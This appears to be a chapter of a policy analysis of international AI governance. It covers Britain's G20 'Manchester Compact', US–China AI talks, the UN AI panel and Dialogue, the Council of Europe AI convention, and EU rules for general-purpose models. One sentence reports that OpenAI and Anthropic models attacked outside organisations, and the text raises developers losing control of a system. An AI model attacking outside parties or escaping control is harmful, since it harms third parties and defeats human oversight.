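Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026 and wants to use it for a safety agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the idea to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office calls it the "Manchester Compact", after the city that will host the leaders' summit in November 2027. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising reporting by Politico, lists its four principles:

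- Humans should keep control of AI.
- AI laboratories should be open about new discoveries.
- Independent bodies should verify how developers manage risks.
- Countries should make the most of AI's benefits.

Human control and wider benefits are the easiest of these to accept, at least as general principles, while independent verification will be much harder. In 2024, ministers in Seoul, including the American one, supported "credible external evaluations" of frontier models, but the US government has changed since then. China did not sign that statement and, in Chatham House's view, cannot accept outside access to model weights. Disclosure could face similar objections if a discovery has commercial value or military uses.

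Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has called Britain an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. Trump acknowledges some risks from AI but has called warnings that it threatens human survival a "hoax".

The presidency will give Britain less power than it gave the United States. A chair that wants modest change can often get it under consensus, but the least enthusiastic member limits what an ambitious chair can achieve, as happened to State 9 in the earlier four-state example. Britain can put frontier AI on the agenda, but either the United States or China could still block the result.

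One senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government would need something close to a "coalition of the willing". That would make the compact an opt-in text, like the summit declarations. Members could agree on how to test models sold in their own countries without waiting for everyone else, but they could not check models that American or Chinese developers kept for internal use unless those developers cooperated.

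Some British officials therefore favour starting with technical standards that AI companies would largely monitor themselves. A formal global agreement, which they expect the United States, China or both to resist, would come later. The companies may be more willing than their governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both raised the need for international standards and oversight around the time of the Chapel Hill meeting, according to Infocom. But self-monitoring would not really meet Burnham's third principle.

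The plan is still vague. Burnham and his team worked on the four principles over the weekend before the hearing, and a member of parliament from his own party complained that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted. Britain had refused to sign in Paris because the text lacked practical clarity on governance, and by that standard its own principles need much more detail.

The timetable is also awkward, because the Manchester summit takes place in November 2027, which Burnham told the committee would be "too late" to agree safeguards. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for Britain in the G20, expects only something "very high-level" before detailed talks begin in 2027. The leaders' representatives usually outline an agreement in their meetings between December and March.

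As of 5 December 2026, G20 leaders were due to consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption at their upcoming summit at Trump's golf club near Miami. Enikos reports that they are unlikely to hold a separate session on technology and that the war in Ukraine will probably dominate. British officials plan to promote their four principles in private conversations there.

### A bargain between two states

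The United States and China have meanwhile begun to discuss AI directly. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The two presidents returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese government said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released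 after the talks included this point.

Two governments can reach an unwritten understanding quickly and without legislative approval. But they can later disagree about what they promised, and other countries have no text to join. The incident channel is more concrete than the guardrails, since officials can use it before the two sides agree on any limits.

Two governments should find it easier to reach a deal than 21, especially when they are the two whose participation matters most. They can also trade things that the rest of the G20 cannot offer, such as access to American chips. So far the United States has not offered that access, and Lutnick said in Chapel Hill that he saw no reason to ease the export restrictions.

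A deal between the United States and China could make a wider one easier to reach. If the two agreed on a text about human control or incident reporting, Britain could bring it to the G20, where few governments would want to block it. But the other members would have had little say in the text, and it might leave out their concerns, such as affordable access to models.

An emergency channel between the two powers could also make a wider agreement harder. They would lose less if the G20 failed to create one, so they would have less reason to make concessions to Britain. They may also treat whatever they have agreed as the most that anyone should ask of them.

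### Whether it takes a crisis

Some analysts doubt that any chair or summit can solve the problem. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that the main actors' interests are too far apart for better-designed summits to help. It points to the rivalry between the two leading powers and other governments' worries about access to AI. It also notes that companies have far more resources than regulators, citing an estimate that large cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, whereas the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.

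Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction becomes too great, for example after AI causes a financial collapse or developers lose control of a system. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. Such shocks draw attention to a danger and can weaken vetoes, but only for a short time. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare treaty texts in advance, give AI security institutes emergency roles and develop ways to shut models down.

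A crisis could make the least enthusiastic state accept stricter rules, as the worse fallback did in the four-state example. It could also change what that state wants. If State 3's ideal rose from 3 to 5 while the fallback stayed at 2, the state would accept rules up to 8 instead of 4. But a crisis that alarmed only State 9, which already wanted strict rules, would leave the range of acceptable rules unchanged.

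The events of 2026 offer mixed evidence. Infocom reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations before the Chapel Hill meeting, yet the ministers endorsed principles that do not mention AI. These incidents may have been too small to be the kind of crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind. But a source told Politico that a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions department in November convinced Burnham that the situation was getting serious. Other allies attributed his change of mind to a gradual build-up of warnings.

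The best reply to the crisis argument is that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to cooperate. The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration and opened their incident channel without a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that not every crisis leads to reform, and describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed. An AI disaster might even make the two powers less willing to cooperate, particularly if each blamed the other or thought that a stronger military AI would protect it from the next attack.

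Neither Bletchley nor the incident channel involved binding limits, so Chatham House's pessimism about enforceable rules still looks justified. The case for waiting is weak for narrower measures, such as sharing warnings, because both powers can benefit from them without giving up their lead.

Summits may also be part of the preparation that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. They find that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions and expertise. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to build links between their AI safety institutes and supported a shared scientific report on AI's risks.

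Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, won support for tighter financial regulation after banks had failed. Burnham hopes to get agreement before a comparable disaster. If the United States or China refuses in 2027, Britain could still finish a detailed text on disclosure and independent checks with willing governments, so the text is ready to sign if an accident changes the others' minds.

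## The UN General Assembly's AI panel and dialogue

Unlike the G20, the UN General Assembly can outvote an objector, but it adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. Sponsors like to show that no government objected, and they often weaken a text to do so.

The Assembly can create a UN body, appoint its members and set its tasks by majority vote, but it can only make recommendations to governments. A government that loses a vote may therefore have to accept a new body, but it can ignore that body's advice.

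The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote in August 2025. It did vote on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, appointing them by 117 votes to 2 over the objections of the United States.

### How the 2025 resolution became weaker

Governments promised to create the panel and the Dialogue in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They negotiated the details for most of 2025, and the UN General Assembly set them out in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel works from existing research and has no power to demand information from developers.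 The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year.

Negotiators changed their minds several times about what the Dialogue should lead to:

| Text | Planned result on AI governance |
|---|---|
| Draft of 4 June 2025 | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Draft of 24 June | A separate General Assembly resolution before the review |
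| Draft of 17 July | A negotiated declaration of "common understandings" |
| Resolution of 26 August | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

The plan became more ambitious in June, then weaker. The proposal for a separate resolution was contentious, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors who led the talks, circulated what they called the final draft and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. Under this "silence procedure", a text stands if nobody objects in time. But the Assembly did not adopt a text for another five weeks, and by then the declaration had been dropped, so at least one government had probably objected.

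The exclusion of military AI also grew from draft to draft. In early June the UN (2025) draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. Three weeks later, negotiators added that the resolution did not cover military uses. The final text also limits the panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters. Russia, which has a veto in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons but not in the Assembly, stressed this limit after the adoption and said that existing forums, above all the Geneva talks, already dealt with the subject.

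This is a serious gap for frontier AI because the same model can write business software and help plan a cyberattack. The panel can study how criminals might misuse such a model, but if it examines how armed forces might use one, a government can object that the panel has exceeded its mandate.

The final text left out several proposals from developing countries. An earlier draft would have let a "Plenary on AI" elect half of a 20-member committee that would choose the panel, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Under the final text, the Secretary-General instead recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Iran complained that negotiators had also dropped proposals to negotiate an outcome every two years and to offer fellowships to experts from developing countries.

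Other parts of the text became stronger. The resolution requires candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which the early June draft only encouraged. The draft also listed "capacity gaps" as a topic for the Dialogue without elaborating, and the resolution adds access to AI applications and help for developing countries with high-performance computing. These additions gave developing countries something in return for the weaker outcome, but only as a topic for discussion, with no money or computers provided.

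### Objecting without asking for a vote

No government asked for a vote on 26 August, but several stated objections. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the meeting (*General Assembly*, 2025), the American representative said "neither is it necessary to agree to areas of common understanding", and that trying to would make the Dialogue less open and frank. The United States also disassociated itself from references to gender and to the UN's development goals. Argentina disassociated itself from the whole resolution.

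A government that disassociates itself from a text lets it pass but puts on record that it does not accept all or part of it. This makes it easier to stand aside, because the government does not have to appear to agree. Observers can also see which governments stood aside reluctantly, which they could not tell from silence alone.

Governments that welcomed the resolution also had complaints. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the process had been tougher than expected and that the EU was "not entirely satisfied" with the result. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates together with China, also joined the consensus, but warned in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) that others should not mistake its flexibility for "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities".

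The Group of 77 can win any vote in the Assembly if its members vote together. It could probably have passed a stronger text, but the Dialogue would then have started with the United States, the leading AI power, openly opposed. The United States also had a reason to avoid a vote, because once a government forces one, the majority has less reason to keep the concessions it made to reach consensus.

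State 3 in the four-state example would be in a similar position if three votes were enough. It should accept any rule milder than the one the other states could impose, and they may offer it a milder rule if they value its support.

The United States was willing to lose a vote on another subject. Later in the same meeting, it requested a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The Assembly adopted that text by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the UN's press summary.

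### The vote on the panel's members

Secretary-General António Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates. When the list reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

A UN press summary (2026) quotes the explanations on both sides. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

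Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter" and repeated that developing countries needed a fair role in shaping AI governance. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, argued that AI creates an interdependence requiring "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Several close American allies, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

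Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to Russian state institutions. Mexico regretted that the Assembly had to vote on the list as a whole.

The American position had hardened since August, when the United States thanked the ambassadors who had steered the text to consensus. By February, the United States also had less to gain from silence. In August it could hope for changes to the wording, but in February the Assembly could only accept or reject 40 names.

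The vote slightly overstates active support, because 72 of the 193 member states did not take part. It still shows how much the decision rule matters. The United States can block appointments to the WTO's appeals body, but the AI panel's members took up their posts at once despite its objection.

The majority could not win American cooperation in the same way. The panel can publish its report without the US government's permission, but American companies hold much of the best evidence about the most capable models. If they share little of it, the panel will have to rely on what outside researchers can find out.

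### A summary that needs no one's approval

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the panel presented a preliminary report. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, had proposed four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

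Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs write a summary of each Dialogue themselves, and governments did not negotiate a text at the meeting. The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. A government could complain about a passage but could not stop publication. It also could not use up the two days arguing over individual words, as delegates did in the autonomous weapons talks.

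The drawback is that no government has accepted the summary. If the co-chairs report agreement on some point, a government can later deny having agreed, and there is no vote or signature to contradict it. By contrast, even the G20's Carolina Principles carry the ministers' endorsement.

The co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

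- AI could do much for development, provided governments weigh its risks and countries build the capacity to use it.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
- Governments should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

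The third point may be optimistic. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares statements made for the meeting and concludes that governments are divided over grounding AI in international human rights law. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted this, while the statements from Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights.

But a group can leave something out of a statement without opposing it. Uruguay had itself spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so the group's joint statement evidently does not cover everything its members want. The 2025 resolution also lists human rights among the Dialogue's topics. The co-chairs may have been right that governments agree on the principle, but negotiating a text would have tested how far they agreed.

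None of the four points deals with testing the most capable models or keeping them under control, although safety was one of the meeting's themes. The co-chairs did not need anyone's approval, so a veto cannot directly explain the omission. They may have heard little agreement on the subject. They also had a reason to avoid provoking governments, since they needed them to remain willing to take part in the next Dialogue.

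### Capacity first or safety first

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN invited written submissions and received more than 1,500. Governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), which carries the UN's announcement. Most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries obtain the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

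These rankings are a rough guide because the contributors chose to contribute and may not be typical. A government that ranks capacity first may still care a good deal about safety, and governments that hope for outside funding for capacity have a reason to stress it.

Still, the result suggests that a text solely about safety would have trouble holding the interest of many of the governments whose consent it needs. A package could combine the two subjects, for example by offering countries access to computing power if they agree to report AI incidents. The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! likewise think access to technology, together with the ability to govern it, is the theme most likely to produce real commitments.

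Such a package would mostly win over governments that are not the main obstacle. The Assembly's majority already supports the UN's work on AI, and capacity-building would be a cost rather than a benefit to the United States. The package makes more sense where other countries' cooperation has practical value, for instance if they host data centers that a developer could use to avoid rules elsewhere.

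China may be a more willing contributor. It urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But if China paid for most of the benefits, the United States might see the package as a way to extend Chinese influence.

Training national regulators to test models would both build capacity and improve safety, and it would cost much less than supplying large numbers of chips.

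### Does including everyone make texts weak?

According to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the presence of every country gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

The history of the resolution partly supports this. Negotiators gave up a declaration, excluded military AI and left governments free to ignore the panel. But the final text still went further than some governments wanted. It kept the "common understandings" that the United States called unnecessary, the development goals that it rejected, and a project that Argentina did not accept at all. The majority could call a vote, so it did not have to satisfy every objector. If each government had held a real veto, some of this would probably have disappeared.

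The number of countries also seems to matter less than which countries take part. The much smaller G20 also avoided frontier AI in its principles. The United States would be just as reluctant in a group of ten, and excluding it would leave out most of the leading developers. Including Argentina or Paraguay limits what a frontier-AI agreement can achieve much less than including the United States does.

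Supporters of the UN process reply that it offers things a smaller group cannot, including legitimacy. Countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, and governments may be slower to adopt rules they had no part in writing. This argument is stronger for rules that many countries must carry out, such as incident reporting, than for a cap on training that applies to a handful of companies.

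The panel could also help by giving governments information. Guterres said that it would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity, according to AP (2026). A government without its own experts may reject a text because it cannot judge the consequences, or accept one because a more powerful country recommends it. Independent advice could help with both problems. It could also lead a reluctant government to accept stricter rules by convincing it that the status quo is more dangerous than it had thought.

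That depends on whether governments trust the panel. Britain urged the panel's members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreements, and to publish them. Good procedures might reassure doubtful governments, but they will not address the American objection that the UN should not be doing this work.

### What New York is meant to produce

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They will have a harder job than their predecessors because, besides writing a summary, they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on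 AI* (2026).

The word "agree" brings back the problem the first co-chairs avoided. The resolution sets no voting rule for the consultations, so governments will probably seek consensus. The United States has already said that common understandings are unnecessary, and according to the first summary, governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

Protecting children and building capacity look like the easiest subjects to agree on, since the first co-chairs found support for both. An understanding on frontier models would be harder to reach, but it could start with a narrow question, such as what counts as a serious AI incident. The United States might let such a text pass and disassociate itself from the parts it dislikes, as it did in 2025.

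If the consultations fail, the co-chairs can still publish their own summary. The Assembly may decide at the September review whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue, and a majority could keep both going without American support. The Assembly could also ask the panel to look more closely at frontier models, but it could not make any developer give the panel access to its models.

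## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first international treaty to create legal duties on AI. Negotiators reached consensus on it in about two years, mainly by letting each government decide how to carry out the most disputed duties. The convention has little to do with frontier models, but negotiators of a frontier-AI treaty would be tempted to use the same method.

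The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation founded in 1949. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries are among its 46 member states. Countries outside Europe can join many of its treaties, including its convention on cybercrime.

### Who negotiated, and on what mandate

A preparatory committee studied the idea of an AI treaty from 2019 to 2021. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers then told a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to draft one. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the text was to be binding, "conducive to innovation" and built mainly on general principles. The ministers decided at the start that the treaty would be binding, whereas the governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have left the question of legal form until last. A reluctant government could then protect itself only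 by weakening the treaty's content.

All 46 member states of the Council of Europe had a vote, and the European Commission negotiated for the EU countries. Eleven non-members took part as observers without a vote: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also took part as observers without a vote. China, India and Russia did not take part.

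*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study, is the fullest account of the talks and draws on seven interviews, mostly with participants. The committee first met in April 2022, but the European Commission deliberately slowed the work while the EU was writing its own AI law. Negotiations in earnest ran from spring 2023 to March 2024. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly approved the draft unanimously in April, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

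Governments drafted the convention in private, without the civil society and industry observers. The Commission had at first favoured a more open process, but the United States, the United Kingdom and some EU countries wanted confidentiality because positions had been leaking. Secrecy probably made it easier for governments to give way, but it left campaigners little time to comment on each draft.

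### Whether the treaty covers companies

The Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default but let each government exempt them. It argued that AI can threaten people's rights whether a public body or a company uses it. The United States would accept duties only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so American negotiators had little authority to promise more. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position.

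A draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December still contained three versions of the article on scope. Option A covered both public and private activities. Option B covered public bodies and asked governments only to take "appropriate steps" on companies. Option C covered both, but let governments deal with companies "progressively".

The final text (Council of Europe, 2024, treaty series no. 225) is closest to Option B. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them. Article 3(1)(b) also requires each party to address the risks from other private actors, but lets it choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures need not include legislation and can be voluntary.

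The Commission did win one condition, which requires each government to declare its chosen route when it signs or ratifies. A government can change its declaration at any time.

Hoxtell describes this compromise as an opt-in for companies, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the second route an opt-out. Neither label quite fits, because parties may not ignore companies altogether but don't have to apply the convention's principles to them. Companies seem to have found little to fear, since their attendance at plenary meetings dropped considerably after a working draft came out in July 2023.

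### The national security exemption

American officials argued that the treaty should cover the use of AI for national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on that use. They also thought that democracies should not exempt themselves if the treaty was to set a global standard.

The Commission could not agree to include national security, because EU governments regard it as their own responsibility and had not authorised the Commission to include it. The United States eventually conceded.

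Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This exemption is wider than one option in the December draft, which covered only "essential" security interests and applied only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final article replaces that condition with an "understanding" that they do. Article 3(4) also excludes national defence. The convention still covers a system that has security uses when a government uses it for civilian purposes.

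The less ambitious side prevailed in both disputes, as Underdal's law of the least ambitious program would predict. In principle, the two sides could have made a package deal, with the United States accepting the Commission's rule on companies and the EU accepting the American position on national security. But the American negotiators lacked authority from Congress to make their concession, and the Commission lacked a mandate from EU governments to make its own.

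### How specific the duties are

Governments disagreed much less about how detailed the convention should be. The Commission and many EU countries, including France and Germany, preferred a general text that many states would join over a demanding one that few would. The United States and its allies also wanted flexibility. The main opposition came from campaign groups without a vote, such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, which wanted enforceable rights, independent oversight and bans on some uses of AI.

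Much of the convention's flexibility comes from Article 1(2), which requires parties to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures. A government that thinks its existing laws are good enough can keep them and comply. The measures can also vary with the severity and probability of harm, and under Article 6 each party implements the principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system".

Comparing the December draft with the final text shows which duties became weaker:

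| Subject | Strictest wording in the December 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | Create mechanisms for a moratorium or ban | Assess the need for a moratorium or ban (Article 16) |
| Reliability | Ensure adequate safety, security and accuracy requirements | Promote reliability "as appropriate" (Article 12) |
| Health and environment | Take measures to preserve both | Mentioned in the preamble |
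| Whistleblowers | Protect them | No provision |
| Testing before first use | Require it "if appropriate" | Require it "where appropriate", and again after significant changes (Article 16) |

Square brackets in the draft marked most of this wording as unsettled, so governments were not abandoning duties they had already accepted. Hoxtell credits the campaigners with winning the requirement in Article 16 to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

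### Flexible duties instead of payments

No government received money for agreeing to the convention, and a party from outside the Council of Europe has to contribute to the cost of the parties' meetings.

A side-payment compensates a reluctant state for accepting a burden, whereas a flexible duty lets the state choose a lighter one. In the earlier four-state example, State 3 vetoed any common testing rule stricter than 4. If the text instead requires "appropriate" testing from each state, State 3 can choose a strictness of 3 and State 9 can choose 9, so State 3 has no reason to veto it.

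The weakness of this solution is that the states could have chosen the same levels without a treaty. State 9 gains only if the treaty leads State 3 to go further than it would have gone alone. The convention relies on publicity to bring that about. Parties must declare how they will deal with companies, report within two years of joining on what they have done, and appoint independent domestic bodies to oversee compliance.

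The convention also forbids reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude parts of it. The only exception is a reservation that helps federal countries. Most of the articles leave governments so much choice that they seldom need reservations.

Flexible duties work best when each country's rules mainly protect its own people. If a government does little to ensure that people know they are talking to a chatbot, most of the harm stays in that country. But if it does equally little about a model that can help someone make a pathogen, it endangers everyone, and developers might move their riskiest work there. A frontier-AI treaty could let governments choose their own methods, but it would need to hold all of them to the same minimum result.

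### How the United States shaped a text it could not vote on

According to Hoxtell, the United States and the Commission dominated the negotiations, although the United States had no vote. The member states could have adopted a stricter text without US agreement, but the United States would probably not have signed it. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* reports that European countries wanted American support. The United States was home to most of the leading AI companies, so a treaty without it would have had far less reach.

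India, like the Council of Europe, wanted an American signature, which gave the United States similar influence over the New Delhi declaration. Unlike that declaration, the Council of Europe's convention would be binding, so the United States had more reason to use its influence.

The EU also had little to lose by compromising, because its own AI law already bound companies operating in the EU and a weak convention would not change that. A stricter text would have added little at home, so the EU stood to gain mostly from other countries' participation. This may be why it gave up coverage of companies by default, which it had fought for until the final weeks.

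That participation has been disappointing so far. The United States signed on the first day, but Donald Trump returned to the presidency four months later, and Hoxtell considers his administration highly unlikely to ratify the convention. The other governments made their concessions in advance and may never get what they wanted in return. They also cannot easily reverse those concessions, because Article 28 requires every party to accept an amendment.

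Still, other countries also wanted flexibility, and Britain, Canada and Japan might not have signed a stricter text either. To limit the risk of weakening a frontier-AI treaty for a state that never joins, negotiators could make a concession expire if the state that asked for it has not ratified by a set date.

### What the convention means for frontier models

The convention's purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include the most capable models, but the convention does not mention frontier or general-purpose models, set a computing threshold, require companies to report incidents, or limit training. According to the explanatory report, the drafters drew some inspiration from the Bletchley Declaration, but they did not include its warning of catastrophic harm.

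The most relevant duty is in Article 16, which requires parties to have measures to identify and reduce risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". This duty applies when a government buys a frontier model to help decide who receives welfare payments. It applies to the company that built the model for the general market only if that company's government has chosen to extend the convention's obligations to private actors.

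Article 3(3) exempts research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments feared that rules on research would stifle innovation. The exemption is a large gap for frontier AI, because a model may be dangerous during training or internal testing. The article also leaves it unclear whether a model used only by a company's own staff counts as "available".

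The convention reaches further only on information sharing. Under Article 25, parties exchange information "as appropriate" on significant risks, including those in research and the private sector, and the research exemption does not affect this. A government could be expected to tell the others about a dangerous laboratory result, but it would first have to learn of the result, and it might have a reason under the national security exemption to stay silent.

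### Signed by many, ratified by one

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 20 states and the EU as having signed by late October 2026. Fifteen of the states are Council of Europe members, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, so six of the 11 non-members that took part in the talks had not signed.

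Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), so the convention was not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five, and the convention still needed four more. It will take effect about three months after it has them.

The declarations on companies show how the flexible duty works in practice. The EU has said it will apply the convention's obligations to private actors through its own AI law, and Norway has also chosen to apply them directly. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. The database lists no declaration from the United States, Britain or Japan, which can wait until they ratify to make one.

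Countries that took no part in the talks will find it harder to join, because once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers can invite them only if all the parties consent. Any party could therefore keep China out, although Hoxtell describes the treaty as universally open.

### Can the convention become stronger?

Critics say the convention is too weak to matter. Campaigners argued during the talks that most of the risks come from AI that companies design and use, so a treaty that lets governments regulate companies lightly would be largely symbolic. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told GZERO Media that the convention was not especially binding, because it lets governments choose how to deal with companies and exempts national security. The explanatory report partly supports the critics. It states that the convention creates no new human rights obligations, so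 a government with good existing laws might ratify it and change almost nothing.

Defenders reply that a framework convention is meant to start with general commitments. The Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur on the draft, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, regretted that it did not treat public and private actors equally, but her committee expected reporting, peer pressure and evolving interpretation to bring progress over time. The drafters expected governments to do more about companies as national policies developed. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and Hoxtell notes that the cybercrime convention has remained useful for decades because its principles did not depend on particular technologies. Courts may also use the AI convention to interpret existing rights.

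The convention can be strengthened, as its defenders say, but some ways of doing so are much easier than others. Any party can extend the convention's obligations to its own companies without the others' consent, though a later government can reverse that choice just as easily. Willing states could also negotiate a supplementary treaty on frontier models that binds only those that join. Amending the convention itself would be much harder because every party must accept an amendment. Efforts to attract many countries could make amendment harder still, since each new member adds a potential veto, and governments that joined because the duties were light are the most likely to use it.

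Inspecting developers or limiting training would be a new obligation rather than an update, and the Antarctic record suggests that such proposals progress slowly. *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the European Parliament has called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation for technologies with global security implications. The Parliament therefore seems to want something beyond the convention.

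Peer pressure cannot begin until the convention is in force, because the conference that will receive the parties' reports does not yet exist. Its members will have 12 months to adopt rules of procedure by consensus, so the first countries to ratify will each have a veto over how closely it can examine them.

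## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on the developers of frontier models, and the 27 member states adopted it under a rule that did not require unanimity. In late 2023 the three largest members, Germany, France and Italy, jointly opposed such duties. Even the three together could not block the law under that rule, and they eventually voted for it. An EU regulation of this kind applies directly in every member state without national ratification, including any state that votes against it.

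### Who could block the law

The Act needed the approval of both the Council, where governments vote, and the European Parliament, which citizens elect. The Council used its ordinary qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population.

Opponents can prevent a qualified majority by forming a blocking minority, usually of at least four states that together have more than 35% of the EU's population. If only three states vote no, the law passes even when its supporters represent less than 65% of the population, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. Without the four-state minimum, Germany, France and Italy could block any law by themselves. Thirteen states of any size can also block a law, because that leaves only 14 to support it.

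An abstention counts as a vote against, so a government that dislikes a text cannot let it pass by standing aside, as it could under consensus or the Council's version of unanimity.

The Parliament was a second veto player in Tsebelis's sense, and a collective one. Its members do not take instructions from national governments, so Germany's opposition did not bind its German members. If the Parliament and the Council had failed to agree, the whole AI Act would have failed, including the parts that almost every government wanted.

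### The revolt over foundation models

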